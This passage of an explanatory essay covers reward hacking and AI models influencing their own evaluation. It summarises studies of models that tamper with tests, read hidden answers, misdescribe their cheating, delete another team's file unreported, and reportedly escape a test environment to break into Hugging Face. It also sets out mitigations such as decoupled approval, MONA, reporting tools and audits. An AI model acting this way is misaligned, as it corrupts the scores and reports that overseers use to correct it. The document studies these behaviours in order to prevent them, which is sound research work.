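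Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to label computer code as correct or faulty. A human engineer provides the training labels, all of which are right. The agent later sees code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice. Its training doesn't determine whether it will label this code as faulty, or as correct because the engineer would have done so.

A companion theorem covers evaluators who make mistakes during training. If an agent can learn how the mistakes arise, every robustly capable agent is an evaluation simulator. Mistakes that follow no pattern needn't have this effect. When raters give flattering answers an extra point, the mistake is very easy to learn, so this theorem applies more directly to many present reward processes than the one about perfect feedback.

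Both theorems simplify the situation considerably. They cover only questions about the value of a single variable, and they assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables and understand the questions in the same way. That assumption is reasonable for a question like "Does the script count missing ratings as 0?", but a very capable agent might describe a change in a rater's standards using concepts that the designer doesn't have. The companion theorem also assumes that the agent's answer affects nothing except its reward, which would be false if the answer decided whether an influence went ahead.

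The impossibility theorem shows only that training may go wrong, not how likely that is. Real training methods probably find some solutions more easily than others, though we don't know that they favour honest ones. Developers can also use evidence besides behaviour. Friedl and colleagues suggest basing feedback on interpretability methods, which examine a model's internal computation. Many agents trained on feedback could still be honest, but developers can't infer honesty from good answers alone.

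Whenever two goals recommend the same behaviour throughout training, an agent may pursue either of them afterwards. An assistant that avoids everything its designer has caught and rejected might have learned to avoid what an informed designer would reject, or only what this designer can catch. Designers therefore can't be certain from good behaviour in training that an agent cares about the informed designer's verdict, or that it predicts that verdict correctly.

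### How a good predictor can lead to bad choices

Suppose an agent has an honest predictor of the informed designer's verdicts. The agent can influence its reward in 100 ways, of which the designer would endorse 90 and reject 10. The predictor is right 95% of the time about each group, and the agent considers only the influences that the predictor classifies as endorsed.

On average, the predictor approves 85.5 of the 90 good influences (90 × 0.95) and 0.5 of the 10 bad ones (10 × 0.05). About 0.6% of the influences it approves are therefore bad (0.5/86). A designer who checked a random sample of approved influences would probably find nothing wrong.

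But agents don't choose at random. Suppose all the bad influences bring more reward than any good one, as a script that always returns a 5 would. The agent then chooses a bad influence whenever the predictor approves at least one of the ten. If the predictor's errors are independent, the probability of this is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40

The agent ends up with a bad influence about 40% of the time, although the predictor is right in 95% of cases.

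| Predictor's accuracy | Bad influences available | Bad share of approved influences | Chance of choosing a bad one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 10 of 100 | 0.6% | 40% |
| 95% | 50 of 500 | 0.6% | 92% |
| 99% | 10 of 100 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 10 of 100 | 0.01% | 1% |

In the row with 500 influences, the agent searches more widely. The predictor is just as accurate, and the same share of approved influences is bad, but the agent has five times as many chances to find an error it can exploit. A more capable agent can usually think of more options, so the predictor has to improve as the agent does.

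The 40% figure depends on both assumptions. If bad influences brought no more reward than good ones on average, the chance of choosing a bad one would fall to about 0.6%. If the predictor's errors all had the same cause, so that it missed either all ten bad influences or none, the chance would be 5%. Real cases probably lie in between, since some legitimate influences bring high reward and similar exploits may fool a predictor in similar ways.

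A designer can reduce the risk by making the predictor stricter, even if that makes it less accurate overall. Suppose it wrongly approves only 0.1% of bad influences but blocks a third of the good ones. The agent would still have 60 good influences to choose from, and its chance of choosing a bad one would be about 1%. Some of the blocked influences would be useful bug reports or honest questions, but the agent could ask people about these before acting.

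### Do models recognize a clear exploit?

Hardly any designer would endorse an agent that disables the tests meant to check its work. If models can't predict even that, better methods for eliciting their knowledge will be of little use. Researchers have tested whether models can predict it by asking them about exploits and by reading the reasoning that models write before acting.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that exploited bugs in scoring code or subverted the task set-up to get impossibly high scores. METR, an organization that tests AI capabilities, found that the models knew users didn't intend this and disavowed such strategies when asked. It concluded that the models understood what users wanted but seemed misaligned with those goals. One of them, OpenAI's o3, cheated in 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, according to a summary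 of METR's results in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026).

Roth and colleagues ran an experiment in which a program could detect cheating automatically. They gave 12 models 21 text-based games and a file system with planted opportunities to cheat. In Wordle, for example, the agent could open a hidden file with the answer. In other games it could exploit a bug in the rules or read its opponent's private instructions. Each model played every game in five runs of three rounds. Averaged over the kinds of cheating, the models cheated in 17.2% of runs, ranging from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 28.5% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

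Some of this may have been innocent, because the main instructions never mentioned whether the agent could read other files, and a model might open one out of curiosity. But Roth and colleagues found models that acknowledged the rules in their reasoning and dismissed legitimate options before cheating. In a separate test with five models, explicitly forbidding cheating reduced it but didn't eliminate it. Most models also cheated more as the games got harder. Adding disks to a Tower of Hanoi puzzle doesn't change whether reading the solution is cheating, so ignorance of the rules can't easily explain the increase.

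The UK's AI Security Institute found less evidence of understanding in tests where a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system (*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*). The rules limit which systems the model may attack and how. An automated monitor searched the records and found that every model had tried to break these rules in some runs. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4, according to a Chinese news report (茄子, 2026, *最新安全评估报告*).

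AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but said it was permitted, and AISI says they could have genuinely misunderstood the rules. If so, models know the rules less well than METR's results suggest.

However, a model's answers about its own conduct depend on more than its knowledge, because it may excuse what it has done. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) found evidence of this in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*. They trained four small models on programming problems with testing software that a submitted program could fool, for instance by ending the test early with a signal that everything had passed, or by adding a file that made failed tests appear as passes. The instructions described these tricks, and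 different versions ranged from requesting them to prohibiting them. All four models learned to cheat, and prohibiting the tricks only delayed the cheating and made it less frequent.

After training, the researchers questioned one of the models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. It still identified the tricks as cheating, but described its own use of them as a way to prevent cheating. This is a single small model, so larger models may not do the same. But it shows that a model can classify an exploit correctly in general and still misdescribe its own use of it. To find out whether an agent can predict verdicts, a designer should therefore also ask about exploits the agent hasn't used.

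The reasoning that AISI examined is more direct evidence. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it. The Decoder, a news site, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions before carrying them out, so it seems to have known the designer would object and acted anyway. The site also reports that Claude Mythos Preview recognized the rules but treated its own actions as acceptable exceptions, so it may have wrongly predicted that the designer would accept them. The models often wrote nothing about the cheating, so we can't tell from these examples how common either pattern is.

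### When the agent already has the verdict

An experiment could tell agents the verdict so that they don't have to predict it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, did something close to this in 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked in teams and could read a shared record of their teammates' submissions. Some records contained a submission that cheated to pass an automated check, and Vaid varied only the label on it.

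Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled as accepted, but most copied one labelled as rejected too. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. In a related experiment, agents moved to a new problem with an empty record. Of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

An agent learns from a rejected cheat both that somebody disapproved and that the method exists. In these experiments, learning that the method exists often seems to have had more effect. The comparison with the endorsement test is imperfect, because a reviewer's label isn't an informed designer's considered judgment, and an agent might reasonably think the reviewer had made a mistake. But if an agent disregards an actual rejection, predicting that the designer would object probably won't stop it either.

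### How often current models cheat

Agents can have low rates of cheating. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes the test as 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. The published rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over the scenarios. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, also gives rates for several models.

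| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

These rates cover more than reward tampering, because Faisal also counts crossing a forbidden boundary and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it as cheating. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. The rates also can't be compared directly with those from AISI or Roth and colleagues, because the tasks and the definitions of cheating differ.

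Differences in the ability to recognize plain cheating probably don't fully explain the gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%). AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat, and thinks the specific training methods matter a great deal. For clear exploits, then, the main difficulty appears to be getting agents to act on a verdict they can already predict, and some developers have made considerable progress on this. Serious incidents can still happen when the rate is low. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a controlled test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

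Prediction is probably the greater difficulty with influences such as the writing course, where an agent would need to know how a lesson will change a rater and what the designer would think of that change. None of these studies asked models about such cases. They tested exploits that researchers could identify as cheating, so a low rate could equally mean that the agent avoids whatever an informed designer would reject or that it avoids whatever it expects testers to notice. Roth and colleagues reduce this ambiguity by hiding the code that detects cheating, so that the agent can't see which actions will count against it. Even then, an agent that finds the solution to its puzzle in a nearby folder may suspect that it is being tested.

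## What can be used in place of the hypothetical verdict?

Nobody can consult the informed designer, and an agent's predictions of the verdict may be wrong, so designers need practical substitutes. Each substitute changes some part of the formula V(D0, P, m(i)). For example, the designer can answer before the influence happens but without a full briefing, or afterwards with the full records.

### Approval before the consequences arrive

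Suppose the office assistant has to describe each action to its designer before taking it, and the designer scores the description. An action that corrupts the designer's judgment can't raise its own score, because the designer scored it before it happened. As in the endorsement test, the designer judges the action beforehand, but this is the actual designer, who may lack relevant information, rather than a fully informed one.

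Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, regard this arrangement as impractical and propose a way to get a similar effect without making the agent wait. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy. It carries out one, a, and asks for approval of the other, k. Training then adjusts the policy's parameters θ:

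θ_new = θ + α × d̃ × ∇_θ log π_θ(k | s)

Here s is the current state, α is the size of the adjustment, and d̃ is the approval the agent observes, which its action may have corrupted. The last factor is the direction that makes k more likely in state s. High approval therefore makes the agent more likely to take the action it asked about, whichever action it actually took.

For example, suppose honest work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to the next score. If the agent always asks about the action it takes, it observes 1 for work and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Under decoupled approval, let p be the probability that the action it takes is tampering. On average, it observes 1 + 10p when it asks about work and 10p when it asks about tampering, so work scores 1 higher for any value of p.

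Decoupled approval relies on the corruption adding the same amount to the score of every query. Uesato and colleagues prove that the average adjustment is then the same as it would be without corruption. Pressing a button that raises every score equally satisfies this assumption, but flattery usually doesn't. If flattery leads the designer to add 2 points to agreeable answers only, training makes those answers more likely relative to accurate ones, whether or not the assistant has just taken the action it asked about. Decoupled approval gives the assistant no reason to flatter the designer to raise later scores, but if the designer's standards shift anyway, the assistant will be trained to meet the new standards.

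The experiments used REALab, the simulated room in which movable blocks store the agent's feedback. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should gather the small ones first.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
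| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

Most of the improvement came before decoupling. Both approval agents considered only the approval for the current step, so they had no reason to set up later chances to tamper. The agent without decoupling gathered apples until it happened to meet one of the blocks, then threw it to get a higher score. Decoupling reduced tampering to the level of an agent that had nothing to gain from tampering. When the two approval agents used a different learning algorithm, the tampering rates were 26% without decoupling and 12% with it.

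An approximate verdict may become less reliable when it is used as a training signal, as happened with the detector. It caught every episode with tampering when the agent hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to move the blocks a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

However, the approver in these experiments was a neural network that had learned from the true rewards, so it could estimate an action's long-term value. The method worked even though the approver didn't check for tampering. A human designer who couldn't recognize tampering would likewise have to foresee how each action would affect the task, which they probably couldn't do for a subtle lesson on writing style.

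### MONA

*MONA* (2025), by Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, applies a similar idea to longer tasks, including tasks for language models. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning, an action gets credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. MONA trains each action only on

immediate reward + the overseer's approval of the action

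The overseer may think far ahead when approving an action, but what happens later doesn't change the credit the action receives. So the AI won't learn a strategy that works through a later effect on the reward process unless the overseer approves of the strategy's early steps.

The researchers tested this in three environments. In the first, a language model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes a solution that has to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write easy tests, but MONA avoided this. In the second, a model prepares a loan application for review and then decides on it, with rewards that favour a biased decision. Ordinary training led the model to hide the applicant's sensitive details in a text that was supposed to leave them out. The third is a gridworld where the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going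 in, and an ordinary agent learned to block the camera with one box so it could push in more. The MONA agent pushed in one box and did not block the camera.

For the office assistant, MONA would remove the main incentive to spend a month teaching a rater to like plain prose. The first lesson would get no credit for the higher ratings a month later unless the approver scored the lesson well at the time. But MONA doesn't prevent cheating that raises reward within a single step, so the assistant would still be rewarded for a compliment that raises the rating of the answer containing it. MONA also gives up good long-term strategies whose value the overseer can't see, much as the informed designer would reject them if the briefing left out their benefits.

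### Judging one stretch of the future at a time

People find it harder to approve a plan in advance as its consequences become stranger. In their report on eliciting latent knowledge, Christiano and colleagues consider an advertisement that would leave people obsessed with paperclips. People who foresaw this result would reject the plan, but afterwards they would be delighted with it because the advertisement had made them love paperclips.

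Judging beforehand protects people only if they use their own standards. A designer who looks at a forecast of the office in ten years may find it so unfamiliar that they only check whether the staff seem happy. The verdict then depends on how the future staff feel, and the assistant may have manipulated them. The same problem arises if the forecast consists mainly of reports that the future staff will write, because the reports will be cheerful if the assistant has taught the staff to be cheerful.

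One proposed solution is to defer in short steps. The designer of 2028 judges only whether things are going well up to 2029, and if so, trusts the designer of 2029 to judge 2030, rather than judging what 2038 should be like. The argument is that people already live this way, deciding what to do tomorrow and leaving the day after to the person they will be by then. An AI could protect the people making these decisions while they take their time, so their judgment wouldn't have to improve as fast as the AI does.

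People could also use these short-range judgments to list the influences they want, such as conversations with colleagues, instead of trying to spot every manipulative one. That list would be hard to write because colleagues also compete for influence, and some may be using AI advisers to do it.

In the formula, stepwise deference replaces the baseline designer D0 with a series of designers, each of whom judges the next short period. It needs much less foresight than the endorsement test, since each designer has to understand only near-term changes. But it allows the gradual drift described earlier, because the designers could approve every small shift. Comparing each month's standards with the original specification would reveal the drift, though somebody would still have to decide whether the designers had learned something or been worn down.

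### Rules, and somewhere to report

Designers can also judge whole types of influence in advance by writing rules such as "don't edit the tests". A rule replaces a verdict on the particular case, so it is only as good as the designers' foresight. Giving the agent a way to report problems partly makes up for what they didn't foresee, because the agent can describe a mechanism nobody expected and let a person decide.

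In *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, Gomez (2026) measured the effect of each separately and together. Eight models attempted nine programming problems with faulty checkers. Most checkers rejected correct answers because they accepted only one of several valid solutions. Each model tried each problem five times under each set of instructions, for a total of 360 runs per set. A run counted as reward hacking if the model wrote in the expected answers instead of computing them, or changed the test files.

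| What the agent had | Runs with hacking |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary instructions | 23.6% |
| A short instruction not to hack | 16.9% |
| A reporting tool | 15.0% |
| A detailed written policy | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped hacking entirely, and the other two, both Gemini models, did all the remaining hacking. One of them, Gemini 3.5 Flash, hacked more often than usual when it had only the tool or only the policy. The agents weren't just giving up, since they solved 52.5% of problems with both measures, compared with 50.6% under ordinary instructions.

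Of the 154 reports the agents filed, 153 named the real defect, which suggests that the agents often knew what was wrong but needed a reason to mention it. Their visible reasoning or code comments raised a concern about the tests in 797 of all 1,800 runs, but their submitted answers did so in only 213, although they could have at any time. In the runs where the reporting tool was available, reading the agents' reasoning identified the defect 38.2% of the time, and reading the reports as well raised this to 48.3%.

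The result depends partly on wording, because the tool's instructions told the agent that reporting was always preferable to gaming the tests. Gomez therefore can't separate the effect of having somewhere to report from the effect of being told to use it. Nine problems from one programming benchmark are also a narrow basis for predicting what agents will do elsewhere. Every report received the same automatic receipt, so the experiment measured whether agents inform people but didn't test whether people then reach a good verdict.

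The scoring rule sometimes differs from what an informed designer might say. It counts as hacking all 95 runs across the four main conditions in which agents changed a test file, including 70 in which they also submitted a correct solution. An informed designer might forgive some of those 70, if the agent had corrected a faulty test and hidden nothing. The designer would be less likely to endorse a policy of editing any test the agent thinks is wrong, for the reasons given in the case of the repaired scoring script. The rule is a reasonable substitute for the designer's verdict on that policy, even where it is too strict about a single act.

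Reports can be false as well as selective. Gomez cites experiments in which misaligned agents filed false reports to eliminate their competitors, so a designer has to verify a report before acting on it.

### Deciding afterwards what was allowed

An audit gives people a record of what the agent did, which the earlier substitutes lack. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 models on 26 long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. Each model attempted each task eight times, for 2,912 attempts. Language models read every record, and people checked each finding that counted against a model.

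The auditors counted an exploit attempt only if the agent acted and its commands showed that it was pursuing the score without doing the intended work. An agent's written reasoning could support a finding but wasn't necessary, because some models reveal much more of their reasoning than others. Attempts that failed or that the agent later undid still counted.

By this standard, 38 attempts (1.3%) contained an exploit. One model edited the code that collected its changes so that changes outside the permitted folders would be hidden. Another tried to recover the hidden answers by guessing the random seeds that generated them. None of the tampering with the grader raised a score, because the real grader ran separately on a clean copy of the code. Eight exploits of other kinds earned some reward, and the auditors set those scores to zero.

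Eleven borderline cases did not count. In one kind, the agent ran its own measurements through an edited copy of a checker. In another, it briefly edited a local build script. The edited copy affected only the agent's own measurements and could not change the final score, so it wasn't an influence on the reward process in the sense used here. The mechanism matters because a list of commands alone would show an agent modifying a checker, which sounds like tampering. An informed designer would have little reason to object to the edited copy unless the agent went on to report the altered measurements as real ones.

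If the auditors had counted all eleven, the rate would have been at most 1.7%. Their other judgment calls mattered more to the comparison between models. Ten of the 38 exploits were programs that returned stored copies of the public example parts instead of reconstructing new parts from drawings. Cole and colleagues call these the least clear-cut. Gemini 4 Argon has the most exploits, with 11, if these ten are included, but if they are excluded it has 8 and a model called Beam 1.0 has the most, with 9.

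An audit is the closest substitute for the informed verdict when people can follow the mechanism in the records. It uses the real m(i), with a careful reading of the logs as the informing procedure P. But people give their verdict after the influence has happened. That was harmless here because the agents had no contact with the auditors, but a designer who audits an assistant after a year of its flattery is in a much worse position to judge. An audit also comes too late to guide the agent's choice, though published decisions can serve as precedents, as these might for the next agent that wants to experiment on a copy of a checker.

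### Telling the agent that the exploit is allowed

When designers know that the reward process has a flaw but can't remove it before training, they can change what the flaw means to the model by giving it permission to exploit the flaw. In this technique, called inoculation prompting, designers add an instruction during training that asks for the unwanted behaviour, then leave it out when people use the model.

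Two groups described inoculation prompting in October 2025. Tan and colleagues trained a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters. When the training instructions told the model that it always spoke Spanish, it learned to use capitals but still answered in English once the instruction was removed. Because the instruction already accounted for the Spanish, training put less pressure on the model to use Spanish in general. Wichers and colleagues used the method on problems that included code written only to pass the given tests, and found that asking for the bad behaviour during training reduced it afterwards.

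A month later, researchers at Anthropic reported a larger test in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotaging research on AI safety. When the instructions presented cheating as acceptable, the model still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. Evidently, what the model learned from the same exploit depended on whether it had permission.

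A designer can replace the hypothetical verdict with a real "yes" by giving the model permission to use an exploit during training. The designer doesn't want the exploit, which worsens the training signal for the task, but expects that permitting it will limit the damage elsewhere. An informed designer could therefore endorse giving permission and still wish the exploit didn't exist. The permission has to end with training, and the model shouldn't treat it as a standing licence to edit its scoring code.

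The designer also has to know about the exploit to permit it. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) suggests a way to find exploits. The method keeps a model's parameters fixed while a second model repeatedly rewrites the first model's instructions to raise the reward. If the reward has a flaw, the rewritten instructions tend to describe it in plain language.

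In one of the researchers' environments, the reward favours agreeing with delusional ideas, but only when the user trusts AI uncritically. The optimized instructions stated this strategy openly, while a model that learned it through ordinary reinforcement learning rarely mentioned it in its reasoning. Deleting the passages that stated the strategy lowered the observed reward and raised the score for what the researchers actually wanted. In the experiments, a language model that had been told which exploit to look for deleted them, but a designer could do it by hand.

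This informing procedure is quick, since a page of instructions takes a few minutes to read. Biddulph and Carroll chose exploits that a model can carry out without written reasoning, which favours their method in the comparison. In most runs, they also asked the second model to look for exploits. A search like this would be unlikely to find an influence that takes months to change a rater's standards.

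### Instructions and what lies behind them

Rules and permissions don't cover new situations. The October 2026 revision of OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave, addresses this gap. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgment where instructions don't apply. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) quotes OpenAI as calling faithfulness to human intent "the foundation of this approach".

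This could have led to something like the endorsement test, in which the model acts on what people would want if they were better informed, but the Spec does not go that far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage about a user who might, on reflection, regret sending an angry email. The model may raise that possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not treat its prediction of what the user might conclude "as a decision the user has already made". The Spec applies the same approach to instructions from developers and OpenAI, so it also covers the designer of a reward process.

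Under this approach, a prediction of the informed verdict is a reason to tell the designer something, never to act in their place. If the office assistant expects its designer would reject the current rating scheme after seeing how it works, the assistant should explain the scheme to them. The actual designer then decides, knowing at least one relevant thing they didn't know before.

The two approaches give different results when a designer hears the explanation and still makes a choice that a fuller briefing would have changed. The endorsement test would follow the informed designer's choice, and the Spec would follow the actual designer's. The Spec's approach seems right for an agent that may have misjudged the informed verdict or that gains from a particular answer, but it will allow some influences that the informed designer would have rejected. The Spec also describes a goal. Cornelißen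 (2026) points out in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that OpenAI acknowledges the models in use "do not yet fully reflect" it.

### One bug, seven answers

Suppose the office assistant finds the bug in its scoring script, which counts missing ratings as 0. It could report the bug, fix the line on its own, say nothing, or pester users who forget to rate. The informed designer would endorse reporting the bug.

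| Substitute | What it tells the assistant to do |
| --- | --- |
| Decoupled approval | Whichever action the designer scores highest when asked about it |
| MONA | The same, with no credit for the higher scores that follow a repair |
| Stepwise deference | Whatever the present designer expects to leave the next few weeks in good order |
| A rule against editing the script | Leave the script alone; the rule doesn't mention reporting |
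| The rule and a reporting tool | Report the bug, with a diagnosis and a suggested repair |
| Audit | Nothing in advance; past decisions suggest testing a repair only on a copy |
| Permission to edit | Correct the line |

The Model Spec's approach would also lead to a report, because the assistant expects the designer to want the repair but shouldn't count that expectation as consent.

Approval in advance gives the right answer if the designer understands the question. Almost any designer would give a high score to "report a fault in how the script handles missing ratings". A busy designer might also give a high score to "correct line 40 of the script" without considering, as the informed designer would, how often such corrections would be mistaken. A rule against editing avoids this problem, but on its own it would allow the assistant to keep quiet or to pester users.

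Permission is the hardest case. If the designer allowed edits during training only to limit what the assistant would learn from them, the assistant should not make them now that the staff are using it. If the designer has really decided that the assistant may repair the script, editing the script is what the designer asked for, and requiring a record of every change can make the edits safer.

If the bug were reversed, so that the script counted each missing rating as a 5, nine ratings of 4 and one missing rating would average 4.1 instead of 4, and a repair would lower the assistant's average by 0.1. The informed designer's verdict on the report would be the same as before, but an assistant that learns from its average rating would now have a reason to say nothing. Silence doesn't break the rule against editing. The reporting tool would let the assistant report the bug, but the agents in Gomez's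 experiment reported defects that stood in their way, and an assistant may be less likely to report a defect it benefits from. An audit would catch the silence only if the records showed that the assistant had noticed the bug.

MONA and decoupled approval handle the reversed bug better if the designer's approval replaces the average rating as the reward for this kind of action. The assistant then loses nothing when the average falls, and it gains from reporting as long as the designer values reports. The designer can give that approval without knowing about the bug beforehand, because they only need to know that they would want to hear about one.
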